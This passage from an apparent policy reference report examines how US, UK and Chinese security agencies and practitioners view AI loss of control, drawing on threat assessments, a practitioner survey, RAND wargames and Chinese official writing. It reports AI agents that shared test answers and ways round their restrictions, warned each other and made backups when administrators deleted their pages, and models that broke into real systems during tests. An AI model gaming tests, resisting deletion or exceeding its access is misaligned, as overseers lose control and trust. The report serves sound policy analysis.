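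On the day the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment was released, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats. Her prepared remarks are in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). She gave the example of an August 2025 operation in which attackers used an AI tool to extort money from governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions by threatening to expose their data. She did not name the tool or its maker, or attribute the attack to any country, although Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes it as run from China.

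The Defense One headline also goes further than the document. AI isn't on the agencies' list of top concerns for the American homeland, which are organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. The article itself describes AI more cautiously, as a force that affects the other threats rather than a threat of its own.

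The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2024 Intelligence Community Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) puts AI in a section on disruptive technology. It mentions "unintended consequences" of progress in AI, including deepfakes, computer viruses written by AI, and new chemical weapons. The 2025 edition concentrates on foreign armed forces and Chinese strategy, judging by the account in Defense One and by Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*.

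| Assessment | Misuse | Rivals | Keeping AI under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, technology section | Deepfakes, AI-written viruses, new chemical weapons | Chinese surveillance and "intelligent weapons", Russian deepfakes | Not mentioned in the section |
| 2025, as Dawn and Defense One report it | Fake news, false personas and attack networks run by China's military | China's plan to lead by 2030, Russia's use of AI against drones | Neither article mentions it |
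| 2026 | A brief remark on weapons design and cyber operations | China as the most capable competitor | Two sentences |

The aim of staying ahead of China appears in both Trump-era editions. The 2026 edition was the first to mention human control, if only in passing, and the detailed warnings about misuse shrank. Together, these changes don't show a trend toward more or less concern.

The format also helps explain the absence of American models, which is therefore limited evidence of what officials believe. Congress asks about worldwide threats, and the agencies say they concentrate on the coming year. An official who expected an American laboratory to lose control of a system in 2029 would have no obvious place to say so. The agencies do cover attackers who live in the United States, but mostly because of their ties to foreign groups or ideologies.

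Former officials can speak more freely. The best-known example is Ben Buchanan, who was the special adviser on AI in President Joe Biden's White House. In March 2025 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that extremely capable systems were coming within a couple of years, quite likely while Trump was president. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit them. He also considered American leadership in AI fundamental to national security because of the military, intelligence and economic power it could bring. The forum discussion quoted at the start of this reference took its name from the interview's title, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming".

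One adviser's forecast isn't enough to support that title. Buchanan had worked for the president, not an intelligence agency, and the heads of AI companies were publicly giving similar dates at the time. But the interview does show that a senior White House official expected AGI soon, took its dangers seriously enough to work on them, and still wanted his country to build it first, as the race argument predicts. He also wanted safety testing and limits on chip exports, so he wasn't simply accepting the risk.

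### Accidents

Western agencies say less about unintended harm. The 2026 American assessment comes closest, in a sentence about using AI in war and intelligence for tasks such as choosing targets, steering uncrewed vehicles and sorting through large amounts of data. The U.S. Intelligence Community says that these uses carry risks, and that careful engineering should reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely.

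This is the only place in the document where the agencies seem to include their own side's AI among the hazards, since the examples include American analysts' use of it. They don't explain what could go wrong. A drone that attacks the wrong truck would count, and a system that ignores an order to stop might too. They propose fixing the problem through engineering before deployment, which is close to Danzig's advice and doesn't involve building less AI.

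Elsewhere in the same assessment, the agencies warn that advances in biotechnology could lead to the unintentional release of pathogens, but they give no equivalent warning about an accident at an AI laboratory. They may have considered such an accident unlikely in the next year, or they may have left it out because the leading AI laboratories are American. It is also possible that nobody on the drafting team worked on the subject.

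### Loss of control

The British papers of 2023 contain the longest official discussion of these risks, but the intelligence services probably didn't produce it. The main paper, *Frontier AI* (UK government, 2023), has a chapter on loss of control. It considers whether people might gradually hand control to misaligned systems, and whether future systems might actively reduce human control. The paper was published with a notice that it did not represent government policy. Its reviewers were outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for computing, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

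The most quoted sentence comes from the third paper, by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. Its staff concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier systems could pose an existential threat if people failed to align or control them. They added that many experts considered this very unlikely. To threaten humanity, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control of critical systems and prevent people from switching it off. The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, described these findings as based on sources including UK intelligence.

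That attribution seems to confuse two of the three papers. GO-Science (2023) describes its method as desk research and extensive discussion with experts between April and September 2023, and thanks more than 50 of them. The UK government mentioned intelligence assessments only in connection with the paper on generative AI. So the best-known British sentence on AI and human extinction is probably a judgement by government scientists working from open sources. It is some evidence of what ministers had read, but it doesn't establish what MI5 or GCHQ thought.

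McCallum's speech of 16 October 2025 does come from an agency. After terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, he introduced AI as "one last risk I can't ignore". He began with terrorists and hostile states, then turned to autonomous systems that might evade human oversight and control. He called these potential future risks, said he was aware of the danger of hype and was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", and described himself as a technology optimist on the whole. He mentioned no model, company or incident, and gave no probability or date.

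The most important remark in the MI5 chief's speech may be that AI might never "mean" us harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. Nearly all the rest of the speech is about people who intend harm. The remark is fairly strong evidence that MI5's leadership recognises that AI could cause harm without anyone intending it. He also said that one would expect GCHQ and the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, to be thinking deeply about the same issue.

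It is harder to judge how much work lies behind the speech. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on tackling rogue AI. That is a reasonable reading of "We're on the case", but McCallum otherwise spoke only of scoping and thinking, which could involve a large team or a very small one.

By then, other parts of the British state had been working openly on loss of control for some time, according to the House of Lords Library. The AI Security Institute has a team that designs ways to stop models undermining human control. In one, AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour by another AI and people then check what it did. A second team funds research on alignment. The government had also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to respond to a loss-of-control incident. In July 2025, RAND recommended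 a shared definition, criteria for detecting an incident, procedures for raising the alarm, and ways to contain it quickly.

In December 2025 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it warranted close attention. According to the Library's briefing, experts agreed at the time that existing systems could not undermine human control, although the Institute had found that some of the capabilities needed to do so were improving. The British government has talked about the danger and paid people to study it, so it is difficult to argue that it is hiding what it knows. Nor is it ignorant of the danger or indifferent to it. But it has delayed the law it promised, and critics can fairly call its response inadequate.

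American officials have been vaguer. In the written assessment, the agencies call it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. This is unusually close to a policy recommendation, which the intelligence community says it doesn't make. The statement is also too short to interpret with confidence, because "control" could as easily mean a commander's authority over a weapon as human control over an AI that resists correction.

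Gabbard (2026) gave a stronger warning in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, telling the Senate Intelligence Committee that humans must remain in control of machines that could threaten to "autonomously violate the interests of the American people" in every area. She described the machine itself as the threat and didn't mention a foreign operator. She said she was presenting the intelligence community's assessment, not her own opinions. But she introduced many of her judgements with "The IC assesses" and didn't do so here, and the phrase may have come from a speechwriter.

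She also changed the next passage. In the text that ODNI released, she was to say that large-scale adoption of AI poses risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S." At the hearing she left China out of that sentence and called the risks "serious", so the warning she gave doesn't depend on who is ahead. This was a small edit in a speech that covered everything from fentanyl to Sudan, and it would be unwise to infer much from it, but it does show that a US intelligence chief could call AI dangerous in public without blaming a rival.

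The clearest warning connected to the American government came from a contractor. In late 2022 the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small company, to study the security risks of advanced AI. Its report, *Defense in Depth*, appeared in March 2024 and concluded that the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over it could, in the worst case, threaten humanity with extinction. Gladstone recommended emergency safeguards and legal limits on the computing power developers could use to train a model.

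News coverage often presented these as the findings of a US government report. But the document carried a notice that it did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, and the department did not adopt its central proposals. Somebody in the department thought the question was worth paying to study, and officials had a detailed warning on file from early 2024, but that doesn't show they believed it.

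### How much a public statement can prove

Intelligence agencies clear their public statements before release and usually have a purpose in making them. The Five Eyes agencies wanted companies to update their software. McCallum was accounting for his service's work in a year when courts had criticised it. Gabbard told senators that her briefing followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy. The foreword to the assessment she was presenting credits Trump with "sealing" the border with Mexico. Agencies that arrange a threat assessment around a president's priorities will find it awkward to add a danger he hasn't recognised.

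Disinformation is a useful case for interpreting what the agencies leave out. At the 2024 hearing, senior officials said a good deal about AI and false information. Brett Holmgren, the State Department's intelligence chief, said generative AI would make election interference easier for groups with few resources, according to Defense One. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said Russia was using AI in its influence campaigns in Ukraine. William Burns, then head of the CIA, described AI-made videos meant to inspire lone attackers. In 2026 the subject had almost disappeared from the hearing and the report. Meanwhile, the administration had dismantled much of the government's work against misinformation, and the EU's foreign policy chief was still warning about AI-driven "cognitive warfare".

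The agencies cannot have forgotten in two years what they knew in 2024. They may have omitted the danger because they decided it had become less important, but the change in policy explains the omission at least as well. If a well-documented danger can drop out of a public assessment for such reasons, the absence of a more speculative one is very weak evidence that officials haven't considered it, and equally weak evidence that they have and are hiding it.

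Positive statements are stronger evidence, but an agency chief can gain from naming a new threat, because new threats can justify more staff and money. That is a reason to doubt how worried McCallum is, but not to doubt that he is aware of the risk, since he has described AI systems evading human control.

The same speech is little help in judging whether MI5 knowingly accepts the danger, because McCallum discussed no precautions. He said of China that policy choices "are for government, informed by expert security advice". If he applies the same rule to AI, he would advise ministers in private, and his public speeches would look much the same whether he was pressing them to act or telling them not to worry.

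The foreword to the American assessment ends by offering policymakers more information in a classified setting. That material may be more alarming, but agencies classify a text mainly to protect how they learned something, not because its contents are frightening. A classified annex on AI could describe a loss-of-control incident inside a Chinese laboratory, or it could list companies that smuggle chips.

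## What security professionals say in surveys and exercises

Agencies clear what their chiefs say in public, so speeches are a poor guide to what staff think privately. Anonymous surveys avoid that problem, and simulated crises make officials choose between options they would rarely discuss in a speech.

The most detailed survey so far comes from the AI Risk Barometer, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 national security practitioners how dangerous they expect AI to become and how much danger they would accept. The researchers know of no comparable public data, since earlier surveys mostly questioned AI researchers and technology leaders.

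### Who answered

IST invited 350 people, found through its professional networks and participants' referrals, and offered each $150 to answer more than 70 questions. Of these, 111 did so between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them in interviews. About 97 respondents (87 percent) worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior National Security Council staff.

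Among those with government service, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 21 percent, or about 20 people, in the intelligence community. IST didn't publish the intelligence group's answers separately, so the results describe the wider security establishment rather than the spy agencies in particular.

Most questions offered a fixed list of answers. To forecast AI progress, respondents gave the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that each event would have happened. Those with relevant expertise could also answer sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. The researchers used language models to find themes in the written comments, then checked the results by reading the comments.

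The Future of Life Institute, the group campaigning against superintelligence, funded the survey and was IST's partner in the project.

### The threshold

The survey's central measure combines two questions, one of which asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, reports that 40 percent of respondents put the chance at 5 percent or more. The full report adds that 26 percent put it at 10 percent or more.

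The other question was about the highest chance of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. Of all respondents, 35 percent set the limit below 1 percent, and 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including the 12 percent of all respondents who set it at 20 percent or higher. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a figure.

Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their own limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The first two groups are the 61 percent behind IST's headline finding that most respondents place the risk at or above the level they consider acceptable.

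IST overstates this result in places. A heading in the report's appendix says "most experts" placed the risk above their limit, but only 45 percent of the 56 people who gave two definite answers did. Another nine chose the same range for both answers, and their risk estimates may have been slightly under their limits. For example, someone who chose "one percent to under five percent" twice could have meant a risk of 2 percent and a limit of 4. The foreword refers to a majority of respondents, but the 34 people at or above their limit are 31 percent of everyone who took part. If the other 55 had also given two definite answers, the share could have been anywhere from 31 to 80 percent.

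The threshold is the probability of catastrophe at which a respondent would consider it unacceptable to pursue AI leadership. In the press release, IST describes it as people's tolerance for "continuing to pursue global AI leadership". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't tie any pause, law or treaty to crossing it, so it would be wrong to report that 61 percent of security professionals want to stop AI development.

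Another reason for caution is that respondents estimated the risk of a catastrophe from AI in general, which includes Chinese systems and terrorists who use AI to make a virus. They did not estimate how much of that risk comes from America's effort to lead. For example, a respondent might put the total risk at 10 percent and think it would fall only to 8 percent if the United States gave up its lead (both figures are invented). That person could consider the total risk unacceptable and still want to race, for the reasons set out in the race argument.

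The answers on speed and safety suggest that some respondents think this way. Asked how to balance the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29 percent did the same for speed. The foreword calls this a tilt toward caution, but the gap between the two sides is about three people. If most respondents believed that the risk was too high and that slowing down would reduce it, safety should have had a much larger lead. However, some who chose "balanced" may want a slower pace than the present one.

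### Loss of control and warning signs

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median 2032; 80 percent say by 2035 |
| When will AI significantly surpass humans in all domains? | Median 2038; 20 people say never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 percent; the middle half of the answers runs from 15 to 75 percent |
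| Will reliable warning signs come before human-level AI? | 39 percent confident, 39 percent sceptical, 5 percent very confident |
| Could operators regain control of an AI that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace? (42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts) | None highly confident; 28 percent somewhat confident; 48 percent say it depends on how the system is built; 26 percent not confident or think it may be impossible |

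The median respondent in the survey gave a 33 percent chance of losing control of AI. In its press release, IST misreported this as 33 percent of respondents expecting AI to escape human control. IST also added that there would be "no way to regain" control, a condition missing from the finding in the full report.

The median respondent put the chance of loss of control within ten years at 33 percent, but only 40 percent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent or more, even though that question covered a longer period. Someone who holds both typical views must think most losses of control would kill far fewer than 10 million people. Many respondents probably pictured something near the mild end of Apollo Research's scale, such as an AI agent that ignores its limits until somebody shuts it down. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below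 1 percent.

When respondents ranked the three greatest AI threats to American security, they put misuse well ahead. About 72 percent included hostile use of AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, and 39 percent included humans gradually handing decisions over to AI systems. Western agencies' public statements also emphasize misuse, which suggests that the statements reflect what security staff think and not only what agencies choose to publish.

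The survey's question about warning signs concerned the arrival of human-level AI, although the foreword presents the disagreement as one about loss of control. The survey therefore doesn't directly settle whether people would see a loss of control coming. In written comments, however, several respondents described loss of control as a slow erosion of oversight, in which people no longer know what they have handed over to AI or which skills they have lost. Such a process may never produce an obvious moment to raise the alarm. One respondent expected signals but doubted that anyone would be ready for what followed. Others pointed out that the government has no agreed procedure for deciding how to respond to a warning sign.

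Respondents also criticized the government's ability to test AI. They said it invests too little in testing, has no independent process for evaluating systems and has no reliable way to measure what the most advanced models can do, so officials have to take companies' claims on trust. These criticisms come from written comments, so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't give the share of respondents who made them. The government appears to be weak at the precaution its own practitioners most often endorsed, since 74 percent rated model testing as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, more than for any other measure.

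### How far to trust the sample

Even if IST had drawn the 56 people at random, the margin of error on the 61 percent would be about 13 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent and might not be a majority.

A bigger problem is that the sample wasn't random. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs, unlike a typical infantry colonel or an analyst who follows Russian tank production. People who worry about AI are also more likely to know IST's staff and to spend up to 50 minutes on a questionnaire about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. A larger sample doesn't correct biased recruitment, although the foreword says the number of experts was meant to keep the sample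 from leaning too far in either direction.

The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, had an interest in an alarming result. After publication, its lead on AI and national security called the survey a "wake up call for policymakers". IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and two of the four authors work for a separate organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute. The report also includes findings that are inconvenient for a campaign against superintelligence, such as the near-even split on speed and safety. The funding is less likely to have influenced the numbers than which questions IST asked, who agreed to answer and which result became the headline.

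However, the survey closed on 15 July 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of AI agents that had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The same people might give higher estimates today.

### Individuals and their institutions

Despite its faults, the survey is good evidence that at least several dozen experienced people in the American security establishment have thought about catastrophic AI risk. Many of them think the risk is higher than society should accept.

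The survey offers less support for the idea that agencies know something the public doesn't. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that respondents' dates for human-level AI are close to those of public forecasters. Respondents with security clearances may have kept secrets out of their answers, but if classified information pointed to a very different date, one might expect it to have some effect on their anonymous forecasts.

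The 25 people who put the risk above their own limit believe in the danger and object to it, so they are not clear examples of tolerance. Those still in government may be carrying out policies they disagree with, but IST published nothing on how much power they had or whether they had tried to use it.

Twelve percent of respondents would accept at least a 20 percent chance of more than 10 million deaths in return for AI leadership, which is closer to the attitude that people suspect. The sample probably leans towards worry, so this attitude could be more common among security staff in general. It could also be less common, if staff who have never worked on AI would be shocked by the question.

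Respondents' comments about their own institutions fitted better with institutions that had not fully noticed the risk, or whose worried staff lacked influence, than with institutions that tolerated it. They agreed almost unanimously that the national security sector underestimates the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said that senior officials lack technical knowledge and depend on companies for it. But one respondent thought leaders had focused so much on the risk that it held back innovation, and several rejected the idea of AGI as a basis for policy.

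A director or a president could still know of the danger and accept it while their staff objected. Policy can differ from what practitioners say. For example, the Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". But staff would probably be just as worried whether their leaders accepted the risk, doubted it or ignored it. Staff concern is therefore weak evidence about whether leaders tolerate the risk, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

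### A rogue AI in the Situation Room

Simulated crises show how officials might act as well as what they believe. RAND has run the largest series. In each two-hour game, 10 to 16 people face an AI emergency in two stages, usually playing the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. According to Girven, a RAND researcher, the team had run 52 games with nine scenarios in the year to October 2025. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds.

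Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the game most relevant to loss of control in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They ran it four times, starting in the spring of 2025. It begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories, and they don't communicate.

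Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials, including seven who had held top posts. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth game consisted entirely of officials.

In the first stage, every group concentrated on who had launched the attack, because each answer called for a different response. If China had launched it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily prepare to fight China and ask for its cooperation at the same time, so a wrong early guess could ruin the response.

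This gives some support to Richard Danzig's complaint that security institutions prepare for enemies and neglect accidents. But the players had good reason to look for an enemy, since real cyberattacks nearly always have one. Once they learned the truth, every group also saw the need to work with China, and they wished a private channel for discussing rogue AI had already existed.

The participants found that they had no list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, no reliable way to shut down selected machines and no quick way to analyse a hostile AI model. They wanted to counterattack but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also said that the United States had not done the thinking needed for a plan. This is only modest evidence that no plan exists, because an official who knew of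 a secret one would presumably have kept quiet about it.

In all four games, at least some players wanted a plan to continue AI research during such an attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. A disaster caused by AI could therefore become a reason to develop more of it.

The researchers told the players that a rogue AI existed, so the game can't show whether officials expect one. Donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund work on AI safety, paid for the game. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

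### When players choose to race

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) tested the race argument more directly. Players in six games learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for support.

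Players often recommended investment, looser energy rules, and access to sensitive or even classified data for AI companies, all of which would count as encouragement. Their views on China depended largely on how they judged the technology. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

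Predd and colleagues found that the players most worried about AI were less keen to race than the others. If officials generally believed that AI could be catastrophic and wanted to race regardless, both groups should have been about equally keen. The result suggests that people who favour racing mostly do so because they consider the danger smaller or less urgent, which is closer to doubting the risk than to tolerating it. But wanting to race could also lead people to play down the danger, since someone who badly wants to beat China has a motive to do so, and six short games can't separate the two explanations.

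Other exercises have dealt with narrower dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic. The 119 participants included senior government officials. After the Canadian government's workshop of March 2025, Cass-Beggs and da Mota urged governments to start work immediately on the most difficult scenarios because these were becoming more plausible. Their recommendation was not an official Canadian position.

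### When the government has backed the company

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed together. The sessions, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers' own government had publicly supported and funded the company that made it.

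To act against the company, which was a national asset, the ministers would have had to admit a failure and accept political and economic damage. In the second stage, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. Its developer had released it for anyone to download and run, so the government lost most of the leverage it had over FlowGPT.

A government could plausibly begin tolerating a risk this way without planning to. It encourages a company for economic or security reasons, and by the time it discovers the danger, it has too much invested to act. Ministers who held back to protect the company would know about the harm and have some power to reduce it, but they might not know how large the risk was. The officials in the exercise had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on the developer's account of its dangers.

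## What China's security bodies say and do

In the race argument, q is the chance that the rival goes ahead if our side stops. To estimate q, the United States has to look at what Chinese officials believe about AI and what they do about it.

China's main civilian intelligence service is the Ministry of State Security. It dates from 1983, when a counter-intelligence department of the police ministry merged with the Communist Party's Central Investigation Department, according to the journal China Leadership Monitor. The Ministry of State Security runs foreign intelligence and the secret police, and it treats threats to the Party's rule as threats to the nation.

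### What the ministry warns about

The ministry has published warnings about AI since 2023. In November 2023, it wrote that the technology might soon "fundamentally change the existing national security landscape", Cai reported in the South China Morning Post. It warned of leaks, cyberattacks, manipulated data, and effects on the economy and the military. In October 2024, the ministry told the public that chatbots could pass secrets to foreign spies and spread false information, according to the Global Times, a Party-affiliated tabloid. Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks* describes a June 2026 warning about resellers that give Chinese users cheap access to many AI models and may sell their data or infect their devices.

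Its minister, Chen Yixin, has written mostly about rivalry. In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026), he described technological competition between the great powers as "close-quarters combat". He added that the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown AI's enormous influence on future warfare "and even on human civilization". His examples are military, such as identifying targets and helping commanders decide, so the last phrase is probably not a warning of catastrophe.

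Chen's fullest account appeared on 13 September 2026 in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The ministry had first spoken publicly about AI nearly three years earlier, although Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, calls Chen's account its first public statement on the subject. The table is based on the summaries in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* and Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*.

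| Risk on Chen's list | What he had in mind | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyber attack and defence | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which make it easier to find and exploit software flaws | Foreign attackers |
| Leaks | Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products | Careless users and foreign spies |
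| Monopoly | Export controls, closed models and standards set abroad | The United States, which he doesn't name |
| Social governance | Laws and ethical rules that lag behind the technology | The speed of change |
| Warfare | AI's growing part in combat | Rival armed forces |

None of the six headings is loss of control. The fifth comes closest, but it is about regulators who can't keep up. Antena 3 also reports that Chen did not mention human extinction or ask Chinese companies to slow down. Bloomberg's reporters concluded in *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026) that he saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

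Four days later the ministry addressed the risks of advanced AI much more directly. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), it published a WeChat article about a group of OpenAI agents that had reportedly taken over a German programmers' website in May and June. The agents posted more than 10,000 messages, sharing answers to their test tasks and ways to get around their restrictions. When administrators began deleting pages, some agents warned the others and some made backups.

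The ministry argued that one agent overstepping its limits might still be controllable, but that many agents teaching each other to escape detection had already breached AI's safety boundaries. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so the article is fairly strong evidence that China's spy service recognises dangers that don't come from a human enemy. It is weaker evidence of concern about permanently losing control, because the ministry's advice to stop such an agent immediately and keep the records assumes that the agent can be stopped. The article also relied on an incident that was already public, and it criticised an American company for not disclosing the incident sooner.

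### Regulators, researchers and the Party

Other parts of the Chinese state have said more about loss of control than the ministry has. An influential standards body first published a set of guidelines, the AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that the 2025 revision reflects growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Another version came out the day after Chen's article. It focuses on autonomous agents and robots and identifies loss of control as a core risk, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

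Hu Naying, who works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that the academy had reproduced behaviour reported by foreign companies, in which some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu cautioned that such incidents did not show that AI was generally out of control, and that some tests had switched off safeguards that public products have. Hu's proposals include independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, better reporting of incidents, and human approval for actions that involve money, important data or industrial equipment. Hu also admitted that China's methods for testing models during development and monitoring them after release needed work.

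The plainest description of the danger is on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Zhong then explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told only to make paperclips and uses up the whole Earth doing so. The essay cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of complete loss of control, gives a sceptic's reply, and concludes that more and more people consider the risk real. It is far more explicit than the American threat assessment of the same year, which has two sentences on human control. But Zhong blames lax American policy for the incident and insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer.

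Xi Jinping now sounds more worried about AI. *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), by Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, describes a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong" in his speech to scientists on 8 July 2026. Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Zhong recounts that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, Xi asked for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays safe and controllable. The national emergency plan, which the State Council revised in early 2025, also mentions AI security, but this doesn't show that its drafters had in mind a system that escapes control.

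China's binding rules are narrower than these statements. Martin notes that AI services for the public must pass a government security review and register before launch, while the framework that identifies loss of control is only guidance. Rules for public services can keep a chatbot from criticising the Party, but they do much less to control a powerful model that a laboratory uses only internally. Several of the worrying incidents at American companies began during such internal use.

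### Support for faster development

The same leaders encourage AI openly. China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that Xi called for mobilising resources nationwide, for technological self-reliance and for putting applications first at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Chen, the head of the spy service, asked for more research on chips, development frameworks and other core technology, and for faster construction of data pools and computing networks, in the same article that listed his six risks, according to Zaobao. He sees little conflict between the warnings and the request, because most of the dangers on his list are worse for a country that is behind.

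A government that puts applications first could spend a great deal on better factory software and medical chatbots without bringing anyone much closer to superintelligence. But the chips and computing networks that Chen wants would also be useful for building superintelligence, as their American equivalents are.

Evidence on military and covert use is thinner. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which the website Secrss reposted, says major powers should be prudent and responsible about military AI. Chen wrote that whoever has the algorithms for finer perception and more precise strikes will hold the initiative on the battlefield. Martin also mentions leaked technical documents that appeared to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to help with them. If the documents are genuine, the Chinese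 state has the same mixed motives as the NSA.

China comes closest to tolerating a known risk in its support for open models. The framework warns that people could abuse them, and nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. Yet Chen attacked "closed-source ecosystems", and Antena 3 reports that Chinese officials privately warned Washington not to ban Chinese open models. Martin cites analysts who think China supports open models partly to spread its technology and influence standards abroad. The government is therefore promoting open models despite knowing of a risk it has the power to reduce. However, the people who wrote the warning may have had no say in the policy, and the risk they described is mainly misuse.

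### The dialogue with Washington

China and the United States have discussed AI safety before, with modest results. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019. In 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed to start an official dialogue, according to *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report on TAG24. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, then described the dialogue's purpose as keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", a goal that concerns misuse.

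The two presidents went further at their summit in Washington that September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The governments also agreed on a communication channel for serious AI incidents, much like the one players in RAND's rogue-AI game wished they had. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

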